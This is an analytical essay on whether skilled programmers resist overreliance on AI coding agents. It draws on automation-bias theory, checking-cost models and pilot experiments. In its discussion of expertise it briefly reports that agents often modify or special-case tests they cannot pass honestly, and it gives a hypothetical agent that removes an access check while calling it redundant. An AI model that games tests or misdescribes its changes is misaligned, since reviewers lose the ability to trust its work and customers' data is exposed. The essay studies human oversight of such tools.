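# Does expertise protect programmers from overreliance on AI coding tools?

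## The question, and the case for expecting experts to resist

AI coding tools use large language models to write and change software at a programmer's request. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. The strongest tools of late 2026 are coding agents, which plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Programmers overrely on a tool when they rely on it more than its performance justifies. Many people expect beginners to do this more than skilled programmers who know how the tools fail. That is plausible, but it combines several expectations. A person may be skilled at programming, skilled at using the tool, or only wary of it, and these may not all protect against the same mistakes.

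Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, date the arrival of agents to early 2025. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Models also became able to complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the best model METR had measured by January succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly five hours, and that its successor, released two and a half months later, did so on tasks of about twelve hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,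 updated METR's measurements in November, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new figure at about a working week.

A model that sometimes finishes a long task may not finish it dependably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

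Somebody therefore has to check the code, and there is a lot of it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed hundreds of software firms as they adopted AI tools. Agents raised coding output, but reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so part of the gain never reached the finished product. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes their November update as covering 720,542 engineers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which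 is a reason to treat the 45% figure with caution.

### Overreliance and its relatives

Suppose a company's website lets customers download their invoices. Before sending a file, the code checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. A programmer asks an agent to make the page faster. The agent rewrites the function, which makes the page faster but removes the ownership check. Every test still passes, because every test logs in as the invoice's owner. Any customer can now read any other customer's invoices by changing a number in the address bar.

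*Overreliance* is accepting a tool's output, or leaving it unchecked, more often than its reliability and the stakes justify. Whether a programmer who merges a change unread is overrelying therefore depends on whether reading it was worth the effort. Let *p* be the chance that a change of this kind contains a serious fault, *d* the chance that a careful reading finds the fault, *L* the hours of work lost if the fault is released, and *c* the hours the reading takes. Roughly, reading is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose, with invented figures, that one invoice change in fifty has a serious fault, a careful reading catches half of those faults, and a released fault takes 400 hours to put right. Reading each change then saves four hours on average, which justifies spending half an hour on it. If the change only alters the colour of a button, and a fault there takes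 one hour to put right, the same probabilities give an average saving of 36 seconds. The number of unread changes is therefore a poor measure of overreliance.

*Calibration* is the match between how much a person relies on a tool and how reliable it is. If the agent is nearly always right about page layout and often wrong about permissions, a calibrated programmer skims its layout changes and reads the invoice function line by line. Someone who reads both line by line is also miscalibrated, and wastes effort on the layout. *Dependence* is being unable or unwilling to do the work without the tool, whether or not one checks its output well. A programmer who can no longer write the invoice function by hand, but reads the agent's version and spots the missing check, is dependent but not overreliant.

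Two further terms come from older research on people who supervise machines. *Automation bias* is letting an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The programmer wonders whether the change affects permissions, finds the words "access rules unchanged" in the agent's summary, and never opens the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the general pattern: fluent explanations and well-structured code lead developers to skip the scrutiny they would give a colleague's work. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than is warranted and so missing its failures. The last forty changes were fine, so the programmer answers email while the agent works, and the deleted line scrolls past. (The leading account of complacency turns on how people divide their attention between tasks.)

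Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the tool did. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the tool did not point it out. For example, an automated reviewer comments on variable names but not on permissions, and the programmer assumes the permissions are correct. Programmers have many opportunities to make this error, since 47% of respondents in the survey that Kerner reports work in organisations that rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. In a *commission error*, a person follows a tool's recommendation despite available information showing that it is wrong. For example, the agent proposes deleting the ownership check as redundant because another file supposedly performs it. The programmer agrees, even though that file is open in the next tab and contains no such check.

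### Skill, experience and awareness

People use "expertise" to mean at least three things when they discuss these tools. *Programming skill* is the ability to write, read and debug code without help, which researchers usually approximate by years of experience or professional status. *Tool experience* is how long and how much someone has used a particular AI tool. *Risk awareness* is knowing that the tool fails, how it fails, and that people tend to overrely on it.

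A database engineer with twenty years of experience who installed her first agent on Monday would see the missing ownership check if she read the function. But she may not know that agents often modify or special-case a test they cannot pass honestly, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* mentions, so she may trust a passing test too much. A shop owner who has built and run his booking site through an agent every day for a year has a good sense of which requests go wrong, but he cannot read any of the code. A lawyer who handles data breaches might know more than either of them about how agents fail, and understand automation bias well, without ever having programmed or used an agent. She would know to ask whether the access rules were still in place, but could not tell whether the answer was true.

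These are invented people, but the qualities don't always go together in real people either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning faulty code that still passed the available checks, much like the invoice change. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Fawzy and colleagues found that non-coders, novices and professionals recognised the limits of AI-written code about equally, but their ability to check it varied with experience. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents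 approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who did not. Awareness may not be the cause, since heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also have more requests to approve.

### The argument for resistance

Some software engineers expect experts to cope best with AI coding tools. Simon Willison, an engineer of 25 years' standing, writes in *Vibe engineering* (2025) that "AI tools amplify existing expertise." He argues that agents work best for people who already write thorough tests, plan before they build, review code quickly, hunt for edge cases by hand and have an instinct for which work to delegate, and he observes that almost all of these are habits of senior engineers. Nick Liu, who builds infrastructure at Meta, agrees in *Vibe Coding Won't Replace Senior Engineers. It Amplifies Them*, written after Collins Dictionary had made "vibe coding" (asking an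 AI for software in plain language and paying little attention to the code) its word of the year for 2025. He thinks the gap between experienced and inexperienced developers is widening. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar theory, built from a large sample of programmers' blog posts and Reddit threads that the researchers sorted using language models. According to the theory, agents can help or harm software, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The theory summarises what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as untested.

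Willison and Liu are writing mostly about speed and quality. Getting more out of a tool is not the same as knowing when to distrust it, so their view needs some rebuilding before it bears on overreliance. The following seems a fair version:

1. Experts can recognise faulty code when they read it.
2. Experts know where faults cluster, so they look in the right places.
3. Experts can do the work themselves, so they are free to reject what the tool produces.
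4. Experts have more to lose from a failure, so they take more care.

Therefore experts overrely on AI coding tools less than beginners do.

The claim about recognising faulty code is the strongest, and the results of Dissanayake and colleagues lend it some support, but their advanced programmers still left more than 40% of the silent defects in place. Practitioners' explanation is that polished code makes reviewers less careful, which Agarwal and colleagues turn into a testable proposition. One of their sources complains that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs." Reading the finished code also cannot reveal everything an agent did. Agents run commands and open files as they work, and Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code. The natural test of the premise is a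 planted-error experiment, in which researchers make the tool give known wrong output and count who catches it. If experts read the faulty lines and passed them as often as beginners did, that would be evidence against the premise. Researchers would need to check that the experts had read the lines, because an expert who never opened the file has shown nothing about her ability to recognise a fault.

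Knowing where faults cluster is a different kind of knowledge, and twenty years of seeing colleagues' mistakes may be a poor guide to where an agent will make them. Willison concedes that the instinct for what to delegate is "constantly evolving" as the models change. The writer Baldur Bjarnason doubts that anyone can acquire it by trial. In *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, he argues that individuals can hardly assess these tools by trying them, because the tools trigger biases that cloud judgement and their results vary too much for one person's sample to mean much. He adds that people in tech only half-understand the technology and fill the gap with the opinions of peers who are also biased. A forum summary of his earlier post from 2025, *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk*, compares this to the trap that draws people to astrology and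 tarot, and warns that even very intelligent people fall into it.

Bjarnason's argument is stronger against some parts of the case than others. A competent reader can see whether the invoice function checks ownership, whatever their bias about AI in general. But to decide which of fifty changes to look at, that reader must estimate how often the agent fails at each kind of task, and Bjarnason thinks personal experience corrupts such estimates. A study could test them by asking programmers to predict where an agent's faults will fall, then comparing the predictions with the actual faults. If experts predicted no better than beginners, or spent their review time on the wrong files, the premise would fail.

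Years of experience do not guarantee the ability to do the work unaided. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), who has programmed for over a decade and works at a large technology company, describes taking a coding test after a period of handing his work to an agent. He writes that he could have taught the solution but could not produce it, and he gave up on building a tree (a basic way of arranging data) in Java. One case proves little about programmers in general, but it does show that years on the job can be a misleading measure of skill, since a study that used this common measure would have classified Malouf as an expert. Systematic evidence that experience does not protect this ability would have to show that experienced programmers who had used agents for a long time did worse without them than comparable colleagues who had used them little. Experienced programmers might also rely on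 agents too much in a subtler way, by accepting mediocre work that they could easily redo, because redoing it takes an afternoon.

It is less clear that experts have more to lose. A senior engineer is responsible for systems that many people use, and has a reputation to protect. But she also has more work waiting, so an hour of reading is harder to spare. That raises *c*, which on the reckoning above makes checking harder to justify. She may also feel less responsible for faults when someone else shares the job of catching them. Simon Højberg, in an essay that Willison (2025) excerpts, complains of authors who skim their own AI-written code and leave reviewers as "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last." If author and reviewer count on each other, each may feel that the loss would fall on the other. The premise that experts have more to lose would not support the argument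 if they checked changes to invoice access no more closely than changes to button colours, or if higher stakes raised the care they reported but not the number of faults they caught.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that experts can check AI-generated code and have reason to do so. The conclusion depends on a further assumption, that they will. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this: reading code takes time and mental effort, developers tend to avoid it when finishing the task is the priority, and AI tools now give them alternatives, such as asking the AI to test or criticise the code.

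Seven months after his essay on amplified expertise, Willison (2026) reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production software. He compares the agent to another team in a large company, whose code one uses without reading until something breaks, but notes that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also warns of the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from safe practice as normal because nothing has gone wrong so far. He reviews less despite having programming skill, experience with the tools and awareness of the risk. His trust may still be calibrated. His example of code that needs no reading is a simple endpoint that runs a database query and returns the result, and perhaps agents do get those right nearly every time. The invoice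 function, though, is a similar endpoint. The strongest evidence against the missing assumption would be an expert who let the function's fault through one week, then named it at once when somebody showed her the function the next.

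## Theory: how skill could help and still fail to protect

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists who study how people supervise machines were explaining why skilled operators miss faults they can recognise. They attribute these misses mostly to attention and trust, and only partly to knowledge, so experts could easily still miss faults.

### Attention and the feedback loop

The best-known account is by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Earlier researchers had mostly treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and argued that the two overlap, because each depends on where people direct their attention. Applied to a programmer supervising an agent, their model runs roughly like this:

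1. Attention is limited. The programmer also has messages to answer and a second agent running, and a minute spent on one task is lost to the others.
2. Trust steers attention. If the agent has been reliable, watching it seems the least useful thing to do, so her attention drifts to work that will visibly suffer without it.
3. Her checking gets worse. She may skip files altogether, or open the right file and read it without taking it in.
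4. Usually nothing bad happens. The agent was right, the skipped check saved effort, and next time she is a little readier to skip.
5. Occasionally the agent fails and she notices. Her trust drops and her checking recovers.

When people skip a check and nothing goes wrong, that success encourages them to skip checks again. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) likens this to "learned carelessness". The more reliable the tool, the less often a skipped check has bad consequences, and the more easily the habit grows.

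The corrective step looks weak in software, because a failure interrupts the loop only if the person who didn't check the code learns of it. If the agent deletes the invoice function's ownership check, nobody may notice for a year, and the bug report may then go to a different engineer. By then, the programmer who approved the change has had a year of apparent successes.

The loop does not depend on the programmer being ignorant, but skill could weaken it. An expert reads code with less effort, so she saves less by not reading it, and she recognises more of the agent's failures, so more of them correct her trust in it. Experience could also strengthen the loop, because a senior engineer often has more work competing for her attention, and someone who has used a tool for years has seen it succeed many more times. The model does not determine which of these effects is larger.

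Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from the experiments that complacency and automation bias both occur in experts as well as in naive participants, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If this is right, relying on seniority or warnings is risky. But experts may still be affected less than novices, and training might reduce a bias that it cannot prevent. The review is also older than today's AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with AI, but that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It takes experiments to show whether experts are less affected, and by how much.

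### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can also make the human's remaining work harder. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she observed that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Typically that means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Something unusual is usually happening by then, so the operator needs more skill than average.

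Some of the obstacles she describes would stop anyone, however skilled. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Programmers who must click "approve" on every action an agent takes may have the same problem. And when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot follow the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

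Other obstacles bear more directly on expertise. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed a current picture of that particular plant as well as general skill. A programmer builds such a picture while writing code, but a reviewer of an agent's code has to build it afterwards. A reviewer with twenty years of experience will know that invoices need an ownership check, but she can't know from experience alone whether another file the agent wrote yesterday already performs one.

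Skill also fades. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one." She also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day depended on skills their monitors had acquired by working manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. If the same holds for programming, today's experts may be better protected than the next generation of experts, and perhaps better protected than they themselves will be after several years of using AI tools.

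It is unclear how much of this carries over to code. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) uses Bainbridge's ideas to explain why people often lose productivity with generative tools. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades after her paper, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. It added a new one, that cheap cloud computing can make systems less dependable because it lets software developers bypass company procedures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that applying Bainbridge's evidence to code review is an analogy, because that evidence is industrial and predates AI.

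The analogy is weaker for code review, because a reviewer can read a change twice before it is merged, whereas the operator of a chemical plant has to think while the process keeps running. The half-hour limit on vigilance therefore matters more to someone watching an agent run commands than to someone reading a finished change. Lost practice and the lack of a mental picture of the code are problems for both.

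### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. These operators evidently did not trust the automation too much. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice between automatic and manual control, and their work offers the best theoretical reason to expect that skill protects people from overreliance.

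Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. When faults occurred, trust changed gradually over several trials. Lee then fitted a statistical model of how each operator's ratings and choices changed together over time. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The model also described their behaviour in a further experiment with different faults.

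In theory, people tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves. Suppose a beginner and an expert both rate their trust in an agent at seven out of ten. The beginner rates her own ability to write access rules at three, so she delegates, while the expert rates hers at nine and writes the rules herself. More recent findings fit this theory. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), developers who used an agent on the code they knew least reported higher trust in AI than the other participants. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites work on generative AI that found a similar asymmetry between confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself.

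So expertise should give programmers some protection against delegating too much, but it may not lead them to check what they do delegate. An expert who writes her own access rules may still delegate the rest of the page. Lee's fourth experiment is closer to that situation, and in it operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. A programmer can easily be confident in her own coding without distrusting the agent.

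Confidence can even make an expert less careful. If she feels sure that she would spot anything odd at a glance, she has a reason not to look more closely. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes a 1981 paper by Earl Wiener that lists experience, training and knowledge among the causes of complacency. This is a definition rather than a finding, but it describes a real possibility. Self-confidence may also outlast the ability behind it, since Bainbridge's rusty operator may not know that he is rusty.

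Finally, people don't always act on their trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, concluded that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. Workload, time and effort also matter. A programmer facing a deadline may merge code she distrusts.

### Checking often and checking well

These theories bear on two different quantities, which a simple formula keeps apart:

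share of faults caught = share of output checked × chance of finding a fault when checking

Suppose a novice checks 80% of an agent's output and finds 30% of the faults in what she checks. She catches 24% of all the faults. An expert who checks only 30% of the output but finds 80% of the faults in that part also catches 24%. If he checked 60%, he would catch 48%.

So a person can be far better at finding faults and no safer overall. Researchers who give both programmers a faulty function and ask what is wrong with it will find the expert nearly three times as good, but those who count the faults that reach customers will find no difference. Both findings would be correct, so it matters which kind of study one is reading.

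The formula assumes that faults are as common in the unchecked output as in the checked output. Experts may well do better by checking the parts where faults are more likely. Lee and See call trust that varies across a machine's functions *functional specificity*. An expert might, for example, trust an agent with page layout but not with permissions. Suppose he still checks only 30% of the output, but chooses the part that contains 60% of the faults. He then catches 48% of all faults, as many as if he had doubled his checking. But if he checks where human colleagues tend to make mistakes, and the agent makes mistakes elsewhere, his 30% might contain only 10% of the faults. He then catches 8%, a third of what the novice catches.

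A person's chance of finding a fault can also vary. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people sometimes look at something without taking it in. If that cut the expert's chance of finding a fault in code he checks from 80% to 50%, he would catch 15% of all the faults while checking as much code as before.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a more formal model, which adds false alarms and automated checkers. The checker sees noisy evidence about whether an error is present. The precision of that evidence is

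*I* = *I*₀ + *NK* + *G*

where *I*₀ is the evidence available anyway, *K* is the person's capability at the task, *N* is the number of inspection steps, and *G* is the contribution of an automated checker. Capability and inspection multiply here as well, so someone with three times the capability who takes a third of the steps adds nothing extra. The chance of missing an error of size *b* is Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* depends on how many false alarms the checker may raise. Without a limit on false alarms the problem would be trivial, since anybody can catch every error by rejecting everything.

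Some invented values show how an automated checker narrows the gap between expert and novice. Let *I*₀ and *b* both be 1, allow false alarms 5% of the time, and let *NK* be 3 for an expert and 1 for a novice. Working alone, the expert detects 64% of errors and the novice 41%. With an automated checker that contributes 5, they detect 91% and 84%. Most of the expert's advantage seems to have gone, but it returns if the checker breaks, provided the expert has kept his skill.

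### When it is reasonable not to check

The expert who checks 30% of the output may not be doing anything wrong. In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Aerossurance quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

The argument behind the objection starts with a person who has ten things to watch and can look at only one at a time. If one of them hardly ever goes wrong, the best policy is to check it rarely, so even a perfect supervisor will miss some failures that happen between checks. Neither a missed failure nor infrequent checking therefore proves complacency. A researcher has to show that the person checked less than the best policy required.

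This seems right, and it means that researchers need a standard to measure people against, though it doesn't show that complacency is a myth. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built such a standard for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention, then applied it to previously reported experimental data. People working with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as the automation kept succeeding. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

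The choice of standard matters, though. In a Berlin laboratory, Reichenbach and colleagues compared the information people looked at with everything they would have needed to verify a diagnosis completely. That is a demanding standard, and people can reasonably fall short of it if complete verification takes more effort than it is worth.

The rule from the invoice example also applies to code. A check is worth the fault rate × the chance of detecting the fault × the time lost if the fault is missed. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, a programmer reading the change would find it 80% of the time, and missing it loses ten hours. The check is then worth 9.6 minutes, so she should read the change if that takes five minutes but not if it takes fifteen. With a fault rate of 10%, the check is worth 48 minutes, and the fifteen-minute reading is clearly justified.

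Under the same rule, a check by the novice, who finds only 30% of faults, is worth 3.6 minutes at the lower fault rate and 18 at the higher one. The expert gets more out of each check and probably reads faster, so by this standard experts should usually check more than novices. An expert who checks much less needs a justification, such as knowing which changes are safe or having far more valuable things to do.

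The effort of checking deserves as much attention as the fault rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool in a regulated firm can be worth using even when people review everything it produces, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing. Full review is not worthwhile when checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work. People seem to take this effort into account. Explanations from an AI can increase overreliance, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which they reduced it when verifying the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

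The rule requires the true fault rate, but a programmer can only estimate it from her experience. Suppose she noticed no faults in her last forty changes. If 10% of changes were visibly faulty, the chance of such a run would be about 1.5%, so she can reasonably conclude that the visible rate is lower. At 2%, the chance is about 45%. But if the real rate is 10% and she notices only one fault in five, the visible rate is 2%, and her record looks the same as that of someone with a much better tool. She will then value a check at 9.6 minutes when it is really worth 48, and will overrely on the tool even though she responded sensibly to what she saw.

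### What happens as tools improve

If the fault rate falls from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes, the value of a check falls by four-fifths, so programmers should check less. A survey finding that programmers read less of their agents' code than they did two years ago therefore does not by itself show a problem.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models workers who choose how long to check so as to minimise the total time they expect to lose. Below a threshold fault rate, checking takes more time than it is expected to save. Above it, a well-calibrated worker lets faults through at the threshold rate however good the tool is, because she spends less time checking a better tool's output. A better tool therefore speeds up her work without reducing the rate of faults that get through.

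The threshold depends on skill. Suppose that a novice halves the chance of missing a fault with every ten minutes of reading, that an expert does so with every five, and that a missed fault again adds ten hours of work. If both know the true fault rate, they should behave as follows.

| Changes with a fault | Novice reads for | Faults released (novice) | Expert reads for | Faults released (expert) |
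|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 minutes | 2.4% | 15 minutes | 1.2% |
| 5% | 11 minutes | 2.4% | 10 minutes | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0 minutes | 2.0% | 4 minutes | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0 minutes | 1.0% | 0 minutes | 1.0% |

Skill does protect here. When the tool is poor, the expert releases half as many faults as the novice and spends less time reading. But this advantage depends on how accurately she judges the tool. If its true fault rate is 10% and she believes it is 5%, she reads for ten minutes and her rate of released faults is 2.4%, the same as that of a novice who judged the tool correctly. Her advantage also disappears once the tool is good enough that neither should read at all.

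That last row may be further off than it looks, because people give better tools bigger jobs. An agent that once changed a single function now builds a billing system, and a missed fault might waste fifty hours instead of ten. With a 2% fault rate and an 80% chance of detection, the check is worth 48 minutes again, as it was with the worse tool and the smaller job. The larger change also takes longer to read, and the faults that remain may be harder to find.

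Meanwhile, the programmer hears about failures less and less often. If 2% of changes are faulty and one fault in five comes to light, she learns of a failure about once in 250 changes, which gives her very little evidence for adjusting her trust in the tool. Bainbridge saw perhaps a final irony in this: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, might need the greatest investment in training the humans.

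## Experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers

Pilots and air traffic controllers supervise automation as part of their jobs. They are licensed, they practise handling failures, and many have decades of experience. If skill and experience keep people from overrelying on machines, they should protect pilots and controllers. Psychologists have tested this in two ways. Some put people in charge of an automated system and count the failures they miss, which measures complacency. Others rig a decision aid to give bad advice or omit a warning, then count the people who follow the advice or fail to act, which measures automation bias.

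### Missing what the automation misses

Most research on complacency goes back to one set of experiments with non-pilots. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

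Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions that the routine missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor the routine, they caught nearly all the malfunctions it missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

These participants missed malfunctions because they lacked attention rather than knowledge. They could recognise a malfunction, since they almost never missed one when monitoring was their only job. Their chance of finding a fault when checking was therefore close to 1, though being busy may have lowered it a little. So the 33% is roughly the share of malfunctions for which they were looking in the right place at the right time.

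The constant-reliability condition included both steadily poor and steadily good routines, so a good record can't fully explain the drop in vigilance, and steadiness itself seems to matter. A coding agent's reliability varies a great deal between kinds of task. By this result, that variation might keep programmers alert, but presumably only if they notice it.

*Cognitive ergonomics of cockpit automation* (Singh, Molloy and colleagues, 1998) compared pilots with non-pilots. The pilots caught more of the automation's failures, but they were still complacent. This suggests that skill reduces complacency without eliminating it.

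The reason the pilots did better is less clear. They may have been warier of the automation, but they may also have found the steering easier, which would have left them more attention for everything else. If the easier steering is the reason, the advantage may not hold outside the laboratory, where people who work faster tend to receive more work. A senior engineer who finishes her own coding by noon usually starts a second agent rather than spending the afternoon watching the first.

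Galster and Parasuraman (2001) came closer to cockpit conditions than a simulation on a personal computer does. They tested pilots qualified to fly on instruments alone, using a kind of alerting system that airliners carry, the engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS). *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* describes EICAS as automatically monitoring the aircraft's systems, identifying failures and recommending remedies for many of them. Although the pilots were trained to read engine instruments, they detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system's help than when they had to monitor the engines themselves.

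Neither of the earlier experiments shows directly that people looked less, but Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in future air traffic management*, recorded where air traffic controllers were looking. The controllers had to spot pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other, sometimes with an aid that predicted these conflicts. The aid helped when it worked, but when it failed to flag a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss that conflict than when they had no aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than controllers did when working without the aid.

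This is the best evidence from aviation for the attention theory, because it connects the missed failure to a measured change in where professionals looked. It does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because an aid that finds conflicts is supposed to free people to look at other things. Showing overreliance would require knowing how often the aid fails and what else on the screen deserved the controller's attention. But a missed conflict can kill several hundred people, so looking much less is unlikely to be the best policy.

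### Following a wrong instruction

A complacent supervisor misses a problem that nobody pointed out to her. In the experiments on automation bias, the machine recommends a particular action, and evidence against that action is available to the participants.

An early study by Mosier and colleagues (1992) put pilots through a simulated engine fire with a checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of pilots complied when the checklist was electronic and 25% when it was on paper. The comparison is a good one because both groups were trained pilots and had cockpit indicators that contradicted the advice. The size of the gap is less certain because such round percentages suggest small groups. If four crews had used each checklist and the type of checklist made no difference,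 a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly half the time. With twelve crews each, it would occur about 4% of the time.

In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots experienced with computerised cockpits made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation failed several times without alerting them, although other instruments showed that something was wrong. The pilots made omission errors on 55% of these occasions.

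The flight also included a false EICAS message indicating an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots during their preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Every pilot shut the engine down (virtually every pilot, according to the magazine). In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

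The pilots made a commission error by their own standard, which they knew well. Acting before checking the other indicators could be defended because an engine fire that nobody deals with can destroy a four-engined aircraft, whereas the aircraft flies well enough on three engines. But the pilots rejected this reasoning on the questionnaire, and glancing at the other indicators takes far less time than reading a code change.

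*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) looks back on this experiment and a later one with two-person crews. In both, pilots justified the shutdown by saying they had seen several indicators that confirmed the fire, but none of those indicators had been present. This helps explain the questionnaire answers, because the pilots believed in the rule that one needs more than the alert, and some of them seem to have remembered following it.

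Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they are aware of it and defer to the machine anyway. The distinction matters for expertise because experts with the weak form need a reason to look, whereas those with the strong form have looked and still put the machine's output above their own judgement. But the false memories make it hard to tell from pilots' own reports which form they showed, since a pilot who reports having checked may have filled in the check afterwards. Programmers who say they reviewed a change carefully before merging it may be misremembering in the same way.

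### How much of this is the automation's doing

Pilots also miss events when no automation is involved, so the 55% omission rate alone doesn't show how many omissions the aid caused. That requires knowing how many of the same events people would have missed without the aid, a comparison available from an experiment with students but not from the pilot experiment.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. The researchers told those with the aid that it was imperfect but that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students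 followed an average of 3.92 of them.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events correctly, when it actually announced 94%. If overreliance came simply from overestimating a machine, these students should have checked more than they needed to. Evidently a person can have a modest opinion of a tool and still follow its recommendations. This weakens the argument that experts are safe because they have a realistic, or even low, opinion of AI.

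The students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it. They caught more of the ordinary events but lost part of that gain on the rare occasions when the aid was wrong. The aid was therefore worth having, but the errors matter because the students could have used the gauges as well as the aid, and because in a cockpit the rare events may be the ones that cause accidents.

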